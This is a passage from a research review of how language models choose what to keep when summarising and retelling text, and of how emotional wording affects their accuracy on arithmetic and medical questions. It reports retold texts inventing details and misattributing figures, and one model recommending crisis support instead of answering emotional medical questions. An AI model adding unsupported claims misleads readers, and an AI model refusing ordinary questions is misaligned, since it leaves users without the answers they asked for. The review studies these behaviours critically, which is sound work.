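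Training can also make a model omit certain content for reasons unrelated to its importance. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, systematically suppressed emotional content in summaries. The study attributes about 82% of the pressure against emotional words to a training penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. An emotional line might therefore be missing from a 50-word summary even if the model had represented it as important. As with the insulting line in the lift report, checking whether the line returns in a longer summary helps show whether it was cut for lack of space.

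### What models and experts call important

Trienes and colleagues also asked the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a summary to answer each question. Eighteen experts, including three trained physicians for the clinical trials, rated the same questions. The table shows some of the clinical questions, with answerability converted to the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Question | Models' summaries | Models' ratings | Physicians' ratings |
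|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| How participants were selected and divided | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Comparison between treatment and control groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The models rated statistical results above recommendations, as the physicians did, but favoured recommendations in their summaries. Across all datasets, the rank correlation between a model's ratings and its summaries (1 means the same order) was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.56. It was 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for OLMo.

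Noise accounts for some of this mismatch. OLMo's ratings correlated at only 0.20 between runs, so they were too inconsistent to match anything else closely. GPT-4o's ratings were much steadier, at 0.76, and the standard correction for noise would raise its 0.50 correlation only to about 0.58. The models' ratings therefore did not accurately reflect their own priorities, at least with this prompt, which told them to imagine being an expert summarising for a typical reader rather than to predict their own summaries. A later section covers other tests of self-report.

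GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' ratings better (0.53) than its summaries did (0.25). No model's summaries averaged above 0.35. These are averages over scores that differ widely between kinds of document, as the figures for GPT-4o-mini show.

| Documents | Experts with each other | GPT-4o-mini's summaries with experts | Randomly chosen text with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
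| Computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

For meetings, the model agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other, though on only ten questions. For clinical trials and linguistics papers, it matched the experts about as well as random excerpts did. Random excerpts may match the experts to some extent because they are more likely to include facts that a document repeats. The experts barely agreed with each other about astrophysics, so no model could have matched all of them closely.

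Trienes and colleagues caution that the ratings are not a gold standard, because people may rate one fact highly but include a different one when they write a summary.

### Do models of the same family agree?

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, also varied the length limit, but they found that models clustered by family. They asked seven models to summarise 3,000 news articles, 819 chat conversations and 100 French call-centre dialogues, each once at ten lengths from 10 to 100 words. The models were two from the Llama family, four from Qwen2.5 with at most 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.1 as of September 2025.

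Zhou and colleagues measured a word's importance as the share of a document's ten summaries that contain it, so a word in nine of them scores 0.9. About half of all scores were 0.1, and names and central events scored highest. The researchers then compared how each pair of models ranked the words and plotted the distances on a two-dimensional map. All the models were broadly similar, but they tended to group by family, more clearly for news than for chat.

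Trienes and colleagues compared claims and found that models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families, though they did in some cases, such as Llama 3.1 on clinical trials. Newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini, regardless of family.

The choice of unit could explain the difference. Two summaries can support the same claim in different words, such as "doctors" and "physicians". The comparison by Zhou and colleagues covers every word in any model's summary, including words absent from the source, and their examples of high-scoring words include "in". Models in a family share much of their training, so they could easily share wording habits without sharing priorities.

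One result counts against this explanation. The family clusters became more distinct when Zhou and colleagues used a measure that concentrates on the ten top-ranked words, where names and main events are common. Differences in wording alone would probably matter less among those words.

The studies also used different documents and models, and Trienes and colleagues tested no Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues identified the clusters from plots, and they generated only one summary per length, so they could not measure how much a model's summaries vary between runs. The evidence for family-specific priorities is therefore weak. A better test would have a Llama model reword the Qwen summaries without changing any facts. If the reworded summaries clustered with the Llama summaries, the clusters would reflect wording.

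### Position as a rival explanation

Clinical abstracts usually run from background through methods and results to conclusions, so the condition and the focus of the study come near the beginning, the design and the statistics in the middle, and the recommendations near the end. A U-shaped position effect, like the one *ARC* found in legal documents, would therefore favour the same facts as the salience map. Trienes and colleagues did not reorder the abstracts, so their results do not show whether position or salience explains which facts survive. An experimenter could move the statistical results to the top and check whether they then appear in shorter summaries.

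News studies that change the order of the source articles have found small effects. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion, each set in all six orders, and asked for a neutral overview. The overview was closer in meaning to the first article, by 0.02 to 0.04 on an embedding-based score. Neither word overlap nor a check of factual support showed a significant effect. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), putting a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first typically changed a word-overlap score by less than 0.02. Both experiments moved whole articles, so the position of a sentence within a single document might still matter more.

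Because writers put important facts early, it is hard to tell whether a model prefers early text or important facts unless the text is reordered. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, split product reviews and news interviews into thirds. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. Between 4.0% and 7.6% of summaries met this test, depending on the model and the kind of document, though some of those openings may have been more informative.

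In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), who both work at the highlighting company Glasp, controlled for position and length by matching sentences. They took 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 readers, and compared the most-highlighted sentences with others of nearly the same length at nearly the same depth in the same document. They excluded more than a third of the highlighted sentences because these had no suitable match.

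GPT-5.4 then ranked the sentences by importance. The top fifth included 38.4% of the highlighted sentences and 19.9% of their matches. Selecting the opening of each document instead did not favour highlighted sentences over their matches, as expected if the control works. Position and length therefore can't account for the model's agreement with readers. On the same measure, a single human reader predicted the other readers' highlights about as well as GPT-5.4 did.

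This is a closer match with people than Trienes and colleagues found. Nakayashiki and Watanabe suggest that the kind of human judgement, the prompt or the controls could explain the difference, but leave it unresolved. The prompt seems a good candidate, because they asked for a ranking instead of a summary, and GPT-4o's ratings also matched people better than its summaries did. Their models are also much newer, so the closer match may partly reflect two years of progress.

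### Human and model summaries of novels

Human summaries of the same text are another way to check whether a model's emphasis simply follows the material. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models. The researchers used another model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described, then calculated the average sentence's position in the novel, from 0 (the beginning) to 1 (the end).

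| Author of summary | Chapters skipped | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 43% | 0.55 |

Most of the models gave more weight to endings than the editors did. A difference of 0.03 is only about one chapter in a novel of average length, but the averages understate the contrast. The editors covered the novels fairly evenly, while GPT 5.4 and Qwen 2.5 concentrated noticeably on the final segment. A general preference for early text can't explain this. If the models favoured endings only because endings matter more to the plot, the editors should have favoured them as much.

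The full text seems to shift the models' summaries towards the ending. When Hicke and colleagues gave the models only the title and author, the average position fell from 0.57 to 0.53, close to the human figure. But that comparison is noisier, because over a fifth of the sentences in the title-only summaries matched no chapter, compared with 5% when the prompt included the text.

The share of chapters skipped is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for as many paragraphs as needed, and the summaries differed in length. Qwen 2.5's summaries averaged 225 tokens and the editors' averaged 990, so Qwen's had far less space to mention every chapter. GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the editors, but its summaries were also longer, at 1,187 tokens.

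## What happens to emotion and detail in repeated retelling

In a transmission chain, a model retells its own previous output instead of the original document. The experimenter gives the model a text and an instruction, passes the response to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeats this for as many steps as needed. If $s_t$ is the text after $t$ steps and $C$ is the instruction, then

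$$s_{t+1}\sim T(s_t\mid C)$$

where $T$ is the model and $\sim$ means that the next text is a random draw from the responses it might give. Each copy sees only the text it receives, so a fact that drops out is gone unless a later copy happens to guess it.

Small preferences can therefore build up. Suppose a model keeps an emotional line 99% of the time and a dull line 97% of the time. By the formula given earlier, detecting that gap in single summaries would take about 770 responses per line. After 50 retellings, the emotional line survives in $0.99^{50}\approx 61\%$ of chains and the dull one in $0.97^{50}\approx 22\%$, so detecting the difference would take only about 22 chains per line. The experimenter has far fewer texts to score, but producing 22 chains of 50 steps still takes 1,100 responses.

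This calculation assumes the same risk of loss at every step. In the two main experiments below, most of the change happened in the early steps, and the text then stabilised.

### Negative events on a flight to Australia

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced transmission chains in 1932, in which each person retells a story to the next. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT (9 January 2023 version) material from five later experiments with people. They preregistered their own five experiments, recording their predictions and analysis plan in advance. The prompt asked for a shorter summary and added that "if necessary you can omit some information". Each experiment had five chains of three steps.

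In one story, a girl flies to Australia. Some events are good, such as a move to business class, and some are bad, such as sitting near a man "with a nasty cold". Others are ambiguous, such as when she sees a man take an old woman's bag and he could be helping the woman or robbing her.

Acerbi checked each summary for each piece of information in the original and calculated what share of the good and bad events remained. A second coder, who did not know the predictions, repeated the scoring. The share was about 12 percentage points higher for bad events than for good ones. The summaries also mostly presented the ambiguous details as negative.

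| Content retained more | Compared with | Example | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Goes against them | A wife cooks for her husband's boss | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | The man with a cold | 12 |
| Social information | Non-social information | A student has an affair with a professor | 32 |
| Threats | Other negative or neutral statements | A shoe strap can cause sprained ankles | 52 |
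| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | Other content | The hairs of a chin become spiders | 8 |

All five differences were statistically significant and matched the results with people. The largest, in the shoe experiment, is the hardest to interpret. That experiment presented its statements as help for a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a risk of injury is probably the most useful thing to tell him, so the model may have kept the threat because it was relevant. In the social experiment, gossip accounted for most of the advantage. Most of the experiments used only one story each, so some of the differences could come from the particular events in that story.

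Most of the change happened in the first step of the chain, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to produce these biases.

### A library story after 100 retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. At each step, they told the model that the text came from an AI agent and instructed it to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

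One starting text was an invented 195-word news story about a city that will spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The council approves the plan six to three. The library director calls it a turning point, a councilman who voted against it warns of cost overruns, and a survey finds 62% support. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 elements of the story and tracked each one.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 elements (34%) survived. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

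| Type of element | Number in the story | Surviving after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | 100% |
| Sum of money | 1 | Over 50% |
| Quantities, such as 35 new jobs | 3 | Over 50% |
| Organisation | 1 | 50% |
| Dates | 4 | 35% |
| Vote count | 1 | 30% |
| People's names | 3 | 25–50% |
| Percentages | 4 | Under 25% |
| Quotations | 2 | Under 25% |
| Claims, such as an unrealistic timeline | 3 | Under 25% |
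| Hedges, such as "likely to increase" | 2 | Under 25% |
| Duration | 1 | Under 25% |

Claims and hedges disappeared fastest, and half of them were gone after one step. But several rows are based on only one element, and all of them are based on one story. The city's name may have survived every time because the story is about the city, so its survival doesn't show that place names last in general.

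One of Ghafouri and Ferrara's end texts adds and changes details, although they conclude that the chains deleted information without replacing it. The text gives the project a start date of January 2024, but the original gave no year. It also warns of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". In the original, 40% was the overrun on a 2019 parks project that the councilman mentioned as a precedent. A count of surviving elements would include the 40%, even though the figure now describes the wrong project. The text also turns the councilman's opinion about the timeline into a plain statement that delays are highly probable.

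### Five posts about a new job

To study emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post in which someone leaves a job after five years and moves to Seattle. The flattest begins "I'm changing jobs next month." The most intense begins "I'M SHAKING" and mentions happy tears and a racing heart. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated the emotional intensity of each text from 1 (none) to 7 (overwhelming).

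| Starting post | Intensity at start | After 100 steps | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 | 62% |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 | 28% |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 | 88% |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 | 54% |

All five posts became less emotional. The two most intense posts lost over three points each and the others lost less than 1.4, so Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains selectively suppressed intense emotion. But intensity can't fall below 1, so the least intense post had only 1.30 points to lose and lost almost all of them. The last column divides each loss by the largest loss possible, and the result doesn't rise or fall steadily with starting intensity. There was only one post at each intensity level, so the differences may come from the particular posts.

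Ghafouri and Ferrara also describe an "emotional thermostat" that pulls every text towards the same muted level. A method from an earlier study can test this. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains from 20 varied starting texts on six models and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts its final value from its initial value:

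$$\text{final}=I+s\times\text{initial}$$

If the slope $s$ is 0, all chains end at the same value wherever they began, and if it is 1, they fully preserve the differences between the starting texts.

The slope for the five posts is about 0.46, so almost half of the initial difference in intensity remained after 100 steps. Expressed certainty converged much more, so the thermostat description fits certainty well but emotion poorly. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from heavily hedged to absurdly confident. The spread in rated assertiveness shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60 on a 10-point scale, a slope of roughly 0.1, and all ten texts ended near 4.4.

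The posts also became less positive. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the high-intensity post fell from 5.89 to 3.01, slightly below neutral. Its author had been both "thrilled" and "terrified", and Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the distress outlasted the excitement.

A further test used one text containing all five posts, presented as announcements by five different people. The most intense passage fell from 6.85 to 2.51, and the least intense from 2.31 to 1.22. Emotional wording therefore didn't survive any better when it appeared alongside flatter wording.

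### Which emotions remained recognisable

Five more posts told the same basic story with anger, anxiety, joy, hope or disgust. GPT-OSS-20B picked the main emotion of each text from those five options and rated how positive the text was. After the 100 steps, Ghafouri and Ferrara added a final step that instead asked the model to share the information with "a human reader". The table gives the percentage of texts that still had their original label and the positivity ratings.

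| Emotion | Label kept after 100 steps | Label kept after the step for a human | Positivity at start | Positivity after the step for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% | 1.21 | 5.14 |
| Anger | 94% | 59% | 1.28 | 3.67 |
| Joy | 89% | 92% | 7.00 | 6.80 |
| Hope | 32% | 24% | 7.00 | 6.81 |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% | 1.01 | 5.93 |

The high survival of anxiety and anger is consistent with the muting of the first set of posts, because the judge had to choose one of five emotions and could not answer "neutral". A mild report that someone is worried would still count as anxiety.

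After 100 steps, 61% of the disgust texts had become hopeful and 33% anxious. The starting post called the old company a "revolting cesspool" and its staff vile, but it also described an escape to a new job. Without the insults, the post is fairly hopeful. Softening of offensive language seems to explain part of this change, but it can't explain all of it, because the angry post included a wish that the company would burn to the ground, and its retellings nearly always stayed angry.

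Ghafouri and Ferrara propose that basic emotions survive retelling and complex ones do not. This would explain why hope mostly turned into joy, but not what happened to disgust, which psychologists often count as a basic emotion. As with intensity, each emotion was tested with only one post, so the result may depend on that post's wording.

Anxiety fell by 4 percentage points over 100 retellings, then by 69 in the last step, which used a new instruction. Most of the texts whose label changed became hopeful. Another step with the old instruction would have changed very little, so the new instruction almost certainly caused the shift. Ghafouri and Ferrara think the model equates being helpful to a human with being positive. However, the new instruction also left out the request for "the important parts". A cleaner test would keep the old sentence and replace only "the next AI agent" with "a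 human reader".

### What human readers gained and lost

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text. Some read the originals, and others read versions that had gone through 100 steps followed by the final step for a human. The ratings below run from 1 to 7, except for the factual questions.

| Text | Measure | Original | Retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library story | Factual questions answered correctly | 81% | 42% |
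| Hedged text on sweeteners | Author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Overconfident text on sweeteners | Author is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Arguments about a campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Very low-intensity post | Feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Very high-intensity post | Feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Readers of the retold story knew fewer facts because the story had left them out. Their version didn't mention jobs, and only 2% of them knew how many the renovation would create. They noticed that something was missing, and rated the story lower on whether it gave them enough information to form an opinion. They supported the project about as much as people who read the original.

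The gain in credibility is less alarming than it first appears, because Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote the originals to be extreme. The hedged one called any connection between sweeteners and weight "merely hypothetical", and the other declared the benefits an "irrefutable fact". Readers would probably prefer almost any plainer version, so the result doesn't show that retelling makes an ordinary article more credible. More worryingly, the retold version of the hedged text claimed that people typically cancel out the saved calories by eating more later in the day, when the original said only that preferences might shift elsewhere.

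Retelling changed more than the posts' emotional tone. Both retold posts referred to the author as a "user" instead of speaking in the first person, which alone would make a post feel less genuine. The flattest post also included an invented search for housing near a light-rail line.

Readers saw only one retold version of each text, which may not have been typical. Retellings kept percentages in under a quarter of cases overall, but the retold library story included the 62% support figure, and 88% of its readers answered the question about it correctly.

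### Do models favour emotion or mute it?

The 2023 and 2026 studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) counted which events remained and found that ChatGPT favoured bad news and gossip. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) rated the tone of the whole text and found that Gemini made everything calmer.

When retelling a story, a model can keep an upsetting event but describe it calmly. In the lift report, "The caretaker wept as she told us how frightened the trapped tenants had been" might become "Trapped tenants were distressed." Under the 2023 scoring, the event would count as retained, while the 2026 scoring would show a large fall in emotional intensity. The flight story also describes a bad event, the man's cold, with little emotion.

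Some of the 2026 results fit this explanation. Terror seems to have outlasted excitement in the high-intensity post, much as ambiguous events turned negative in the 2023 results. The library story shown to readers kept the risk of overruns and dropped the new jobs and the "turning point". But it also kept the 62% who supported the plan and dropped the 27% who opposed it, so it doesn't clearly favour bad news.

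Gemini still favoured some items over others when they competed for space. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave it four arguments about a controversial campus speaker, either separately or in one text, and counted how many of each argument's key terms survived. The argument about the university's reputation kept 38% of its terms alone and 15% in the combined text. The free-speech argument rose from 18% to 27%, and the one about violence on campus stayed at about 29%. Ghafouri and Ferrara had classified the free-speech and violence arguments in advance as the two more persuasive ones. The experiment shows that results from a text with competing items may not carry over to an item on its own. It isn't evidence of a preference for threats, since only one of the two more persuasive arguments concerned a threat.

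### Emotion in news summaries

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, but it covers a single round of summarising instead of a chain of retellings. It uses summaries of 13,777 political news articles from the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. Automatic classifiers labelled the articles and summaries for negativity, anger and fear.

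| Measure | Reduced, where the article had it | Introduced, where the article did not |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

For an average browser, about 2,350 articles lost the negative label when summarised and about 620 gained it. The share of texts labelled negative fell from 49% of articles to 35–38% of summaries. In Comet, the figures for fear were close, with 17% reduced and 14% introduced.

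Many of the individual changes could be classification errors, since the labels agreed with human judgements 85% of the time for negativity and 74% for fear. Such errors would move articles in both directions, so the overall fall is more trustworthy than the 8.8% of neutral articles that seemed to become negative. Length is another possible cause of the fall, because a short text has less room to express anger. Comparing each summary with an extract of the same length from the article would control for this.

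The gap between anger and fear fits the distinction between events and tone. A writer's anger is often in the wording, which a summary can replace without losing facts, but a report of a missile attack is frightening however calmly it is written. If this is right, summaries should reduce fear mainly in articles that use alarming language about minor risks. Researchers could check this with Xia and colleagues' data.

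### Missing events in life stories

Summaries of life stories fit less well with the idea that models mute the tone but keep the events. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) used three small open models to summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and assessed the summaries.

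The researchers repeatedly found that the models omitted or glossed over painful events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another summary mentioned a father's murder matter-of-factly. One woman had spoken at length about being sexually abused as a child, but the summary did not mention it. The researchers also found the framing too positive.

Only the flat account of the murder clearly has a muted tone. The other two cases are omissions of negative events, which is the opposite of the 2023 result. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why the abuse is missing. Testing for suppression would take the same follow-ups as for the insulting line in the lift report.

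The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked the models to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and to list that person's core values. The most common themes in the summaries were resilience, family and personal growth, which are natural answers to that request. A brother's death might well have appeared if the prompt had asked for the most important events.

### The instruction and the model

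Perez and colleagues provide more general evidence that the instruction matters. They asked models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The more open-ended instructions, which leave more room for a model's own tendencies, pulled texts more strongly towards a common state.

The 2023 and 2026 instructions both let the model leave things out, but for different purposes. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter story, and a story needs its mishaps. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts of some information, for an AI agent, and someone's racing heart may not seem important in that kind of message. The shift from anxiety to hope in the final step confirms that changing the instruction can greatly alter emotional content, although in that step the version for a human was the more positive one.

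Whether the model is older or newer could matter too. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected later models to keep most of the 2023 biases, because developers would have little reason to treat a preference for bad news as harmful. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* attributes the loss of emotional content to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But OpenAI had already trained the January 2023 version of ChatGPT this way, so the method alone can't explain the difference, though a change in how developers apply it might.

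The best-supported of these explanations is that some studies counted events while others rated tone, and this resolves much of the conflict. It does not explain why events are missing from the life stories, for which the prompt and safety training are both plausible causes. It is still unclear whether newer models have lost the preference for bad news, because the newer studies used different texts and instructions.

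One experiment could separate these possibilities. The experimenter would write a plain and an emotional version of each event in the Australia story, then give the stories to an old model and a new one under both the 2023 and the 2026 instructions. They would score each output separately for the events it contains and for its tone. A single retelling step should be enough to show any large effect. An open model from the same period would have to replace the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is no longer available.

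An easier check would use the existing responses. In the text that combined five posts, each author was moving to a different city, with Seattle in the flattest post and Boston in the most intense. Counting how often each city survives would show whether the model kept the emotional author's news more often, even while it muted the emotion. However, the posts ran in order of intensity, so Boston could also survive more often because it came last.

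## Emotional or irrelevant text added to problems with a fixed answer

Adding emotional wording or an irrelevant document to an arithmetic problem doesn't change its answer if the quantities stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the addition. Such problems therefore isolate the influence of irrelevant text, whereas the retelling experiments measured what a model kept. Scoring is also simple, because a program can usually check the answer.

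Suppose that an edit turns $a$ right answers wrong and $b$ wrong answers right, out of $n$ problems. Then

$$\text{loss}=\frac{a-b}{n},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

The $\chi^2$ value is the statistic for McNemar's test, which checks whether $a$ and $b$ differ by more than chance would explain. If an edit breaks 30 of 400 answers and fixes 10, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points and the p-value is about 0.002. If it breaks 110 and fixes 90, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the p-value is about 0.16. This second edit changed half of the answers, so the change in accuracy can also understate the edit's influence.

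### The same problem in six emotions

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) used a specially trained Llama model to rewrite 900 problems to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. The problems came from GSM8K (multi-step school word problems), MultiArith (easier arithmetic) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Software rejected any version that lost a number or a word such as "each" or "twice", and a second model and human reviewers looked for subtler changes. From the versions that passed, the researchers kept the one whose wording differed most from the original.

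The rewriting model could also turn an emotional version back into neutral language without seeing the original. This neutralised version is a control for accidental damage to the problem during the emotional rewrite. If the emotional version had lost a quantity, the neutralised one would normally lack it too, and the solver would still fail. If the solver succeeds, the emotional version contained the necessary information, and its wording was probably the obstacle.

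The following problem is an illustration written for this purpose and doesn't come from the study. The answer is always 18.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A lift makes 6 trips in the morning with 8 people on each. In the afternoon it carries 30 people. How many more people does it carry in the morning than in the afternoon? |
| Emotional (disgust) | Ugh, a filthy lift groans through 6 revolting trips in the morning with 8 sweaty people crammed into each. In the afternoon it carries 30 people through the same stench. How many more people have to endure it in the morning than in the afternoon? |
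| Neutralised | In the morning, a lift makes 6 trips with 8 people on each trip. It carries 30 people in the afternoon. How many more people use it in the morning than in the afternoon? |

Dokme and colleagues tested 12 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and six frontier models: DeepSeek-V3 and five OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-5.4. The models always chose their most probable next token, which removes nearly all sampling noise. The remaining uncertainty is whether different problems would give the same result.

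The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. For the paraphrases, another control, DeepSeek-V3 lengthened each problem with neutral filler.

| Problems | Models | Original | Paraphrase | Emotional | Neutralised | Emotional minus paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Open | 78.6 | 77.3 | 73.5 | 77.4 | −3.8 |
| GSM8K | Frontier | 96.5 | 96.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 | −2.4 |
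| MultiArith | Open | 86.6 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 87.8 | −3.2 |
| MultiArith | Frontier | 98.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Open | 82.5 | 81.3 | 76.3 | 81.3 | −5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Frontier | 96.3 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | −2.7 |

Dokme and colleagues summarise the loss as 2 to 10 points. Results for individual models range more widely, from a loss of 11 points to small gains in three of the 108 comparisons. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the open models' average loss on GSM8K from 5.1 points to 4.2.

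Disgust caused the largest average loss, 6.4 points, followed by fear (5.2), sadness (4.1), anger (2.6), surprise (2.4) and joy (1.9). In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 mph, and the question is how far he is from home. A small Qwen model correctly answered 54 miles for the original, the paraphrase and the neutralised version. For the emotional version, which included the phrase "nauseating trips", it answered 234, the total distance driven.

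### How much neutralising recovers

When a model solved the original problem but failed the emotional version, neutralising that version restored the correct answer 70% of the time. This figure excludes problems that a model solved in emotional form but failed once they were neutralised, so average accuracy is a fairer measure. On GSM8K, the open models regained 3.9 of the 5.1 points of accuracy they had lost. The frontier group regained 0.8 of 2.3 points, and GPT-5.4 regained none.

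The neutralising model made errors in about 2% of cases, which could explain some of the shortfall. Some emotional versions may also have changed the problem. In one original GSM8K problem, children stand 8 to a row, with "7 rows each for 5 different Schools", which makes 280 children. The emotional version has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools", so the natural answer is 56. Llama 3.1 8B multiplied 7 by 8, which Dokme and colleagues present as an error caused by fearful wording.

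The audit found altered mathematics in only 3 of 2,400 emotional versions, so such cases may be rare. They would make little difference to a loss of 5 points, but they could account for much of a loss of 1 or 2. The losses for the strongest models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3) were not statistically significant, partly because these models solved nearly all the problems. The 95% confidence interval for the loss excluded zero for 13 of the other 14 models on GSM8K and for 12 on ARC-Challenge.

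Telling the solver to ignore emotional language was much less reliable than neutralising the text. Dokme and colleagues tested the instruction on eight models and measured the gap in accuracy between original and emotional problems. The instruction nearly closed the gap for Mistral Small (from 2.3 points to 0.1) and slightly narrowed it for Llama 3.1 8B. It made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3 and widened the gap for the other five models, including from 2.4 points to 4.9 for Qwen 2.5 3B. The results give only the gap, so they don't show whether it widened because accuracy fell on emotional problems or rose on original ones. Neutralising the text recovered at least 44% of the lost accuracy for every model.

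### Emotion or rewording?

The comparison with paraphrases supports an effect of emotion in the open models, where 3.8 of the 5.1 points lost on GSM8K remain after subtracting the loss from paraphrasing. No loss remains for the frontier group on MultiArith, because the paraphrases reduced accuracy as much as the emotional versions did. Rewording also explains much of the loss in the four largest open models, which lost an average of 2.3 points on GSM8K with paraphrases and about 3 with the emotional versions. These differences are around ten problems in 400, so the split between rewording and emotion is imprecise.

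The paraphrases also changed the problems less, mostly inserting words such as "exactly" and "promptly" into the original sentences, while the emotional versions were the most heavily reworded ones available. Dokme and colleagues ran a closer control in a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, rewriting every problem in other styles.

| Style | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Emotional | About 3 |
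| Disgusting details in a flat tone, with no emotion words | About 3.5 |
| Shakespearean | None |
| Bureaucratic | None |

Heavy rewording therefore can't explain the loss in these two models, and emotion words aren't necessary for it. Both harmful versions contain vivid material unrelated to the question. Dokme and colleagues conclude that emotionally loaded content competes for the model's attention. The small loss from joy suggests that unpleasant content is worse, unless the joyful versions were less vivid.

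Stronger emotion also did more harm. When the researchers trained the rewriting model to express more of it, the average loss for four solvers rose from 2.8 points to 17.5. The trained model also altered the mathematics in nearly 40% of its versions. The researchers excluded altered versions, but missing even a few in every hundred could have inflated the figure.

### One emotional sentence beside an unchanged question

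Inserting a sentence avoids this problem because it leaves the question unchanged. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a test called EMOFACT, which adds an angry, desperate, happy or sad sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions from ten datasets. One happy sentence is "I just got the job offer I've been hoping for."

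The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, and two fine-tuned versions of each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two base models on five of the datasets with fixed answers.

| Dataset | Llama, sentence before | Llama, sentence after | DeepSeek, sentence before | DeepSeek, sentence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | +9 | +13 | −10 | −1 |
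| LogiQA (logic) | 0 | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −3 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | +5 | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | −1 | −26 | −4 | −8 |

Each dataset contributed 200 questions, except Medical-o1, which contributed 100. Changes of two or three points may therefore be noise, but the 26-point fall is too large to be. Shi and colleagues found that Llama sometimes responded to emotional medical questions by recommending crisis support instead of answering. Part of the fall therefore comes from the model interpreting the request differently, and counting those responses separately would show how much its medical reasoning worsened.

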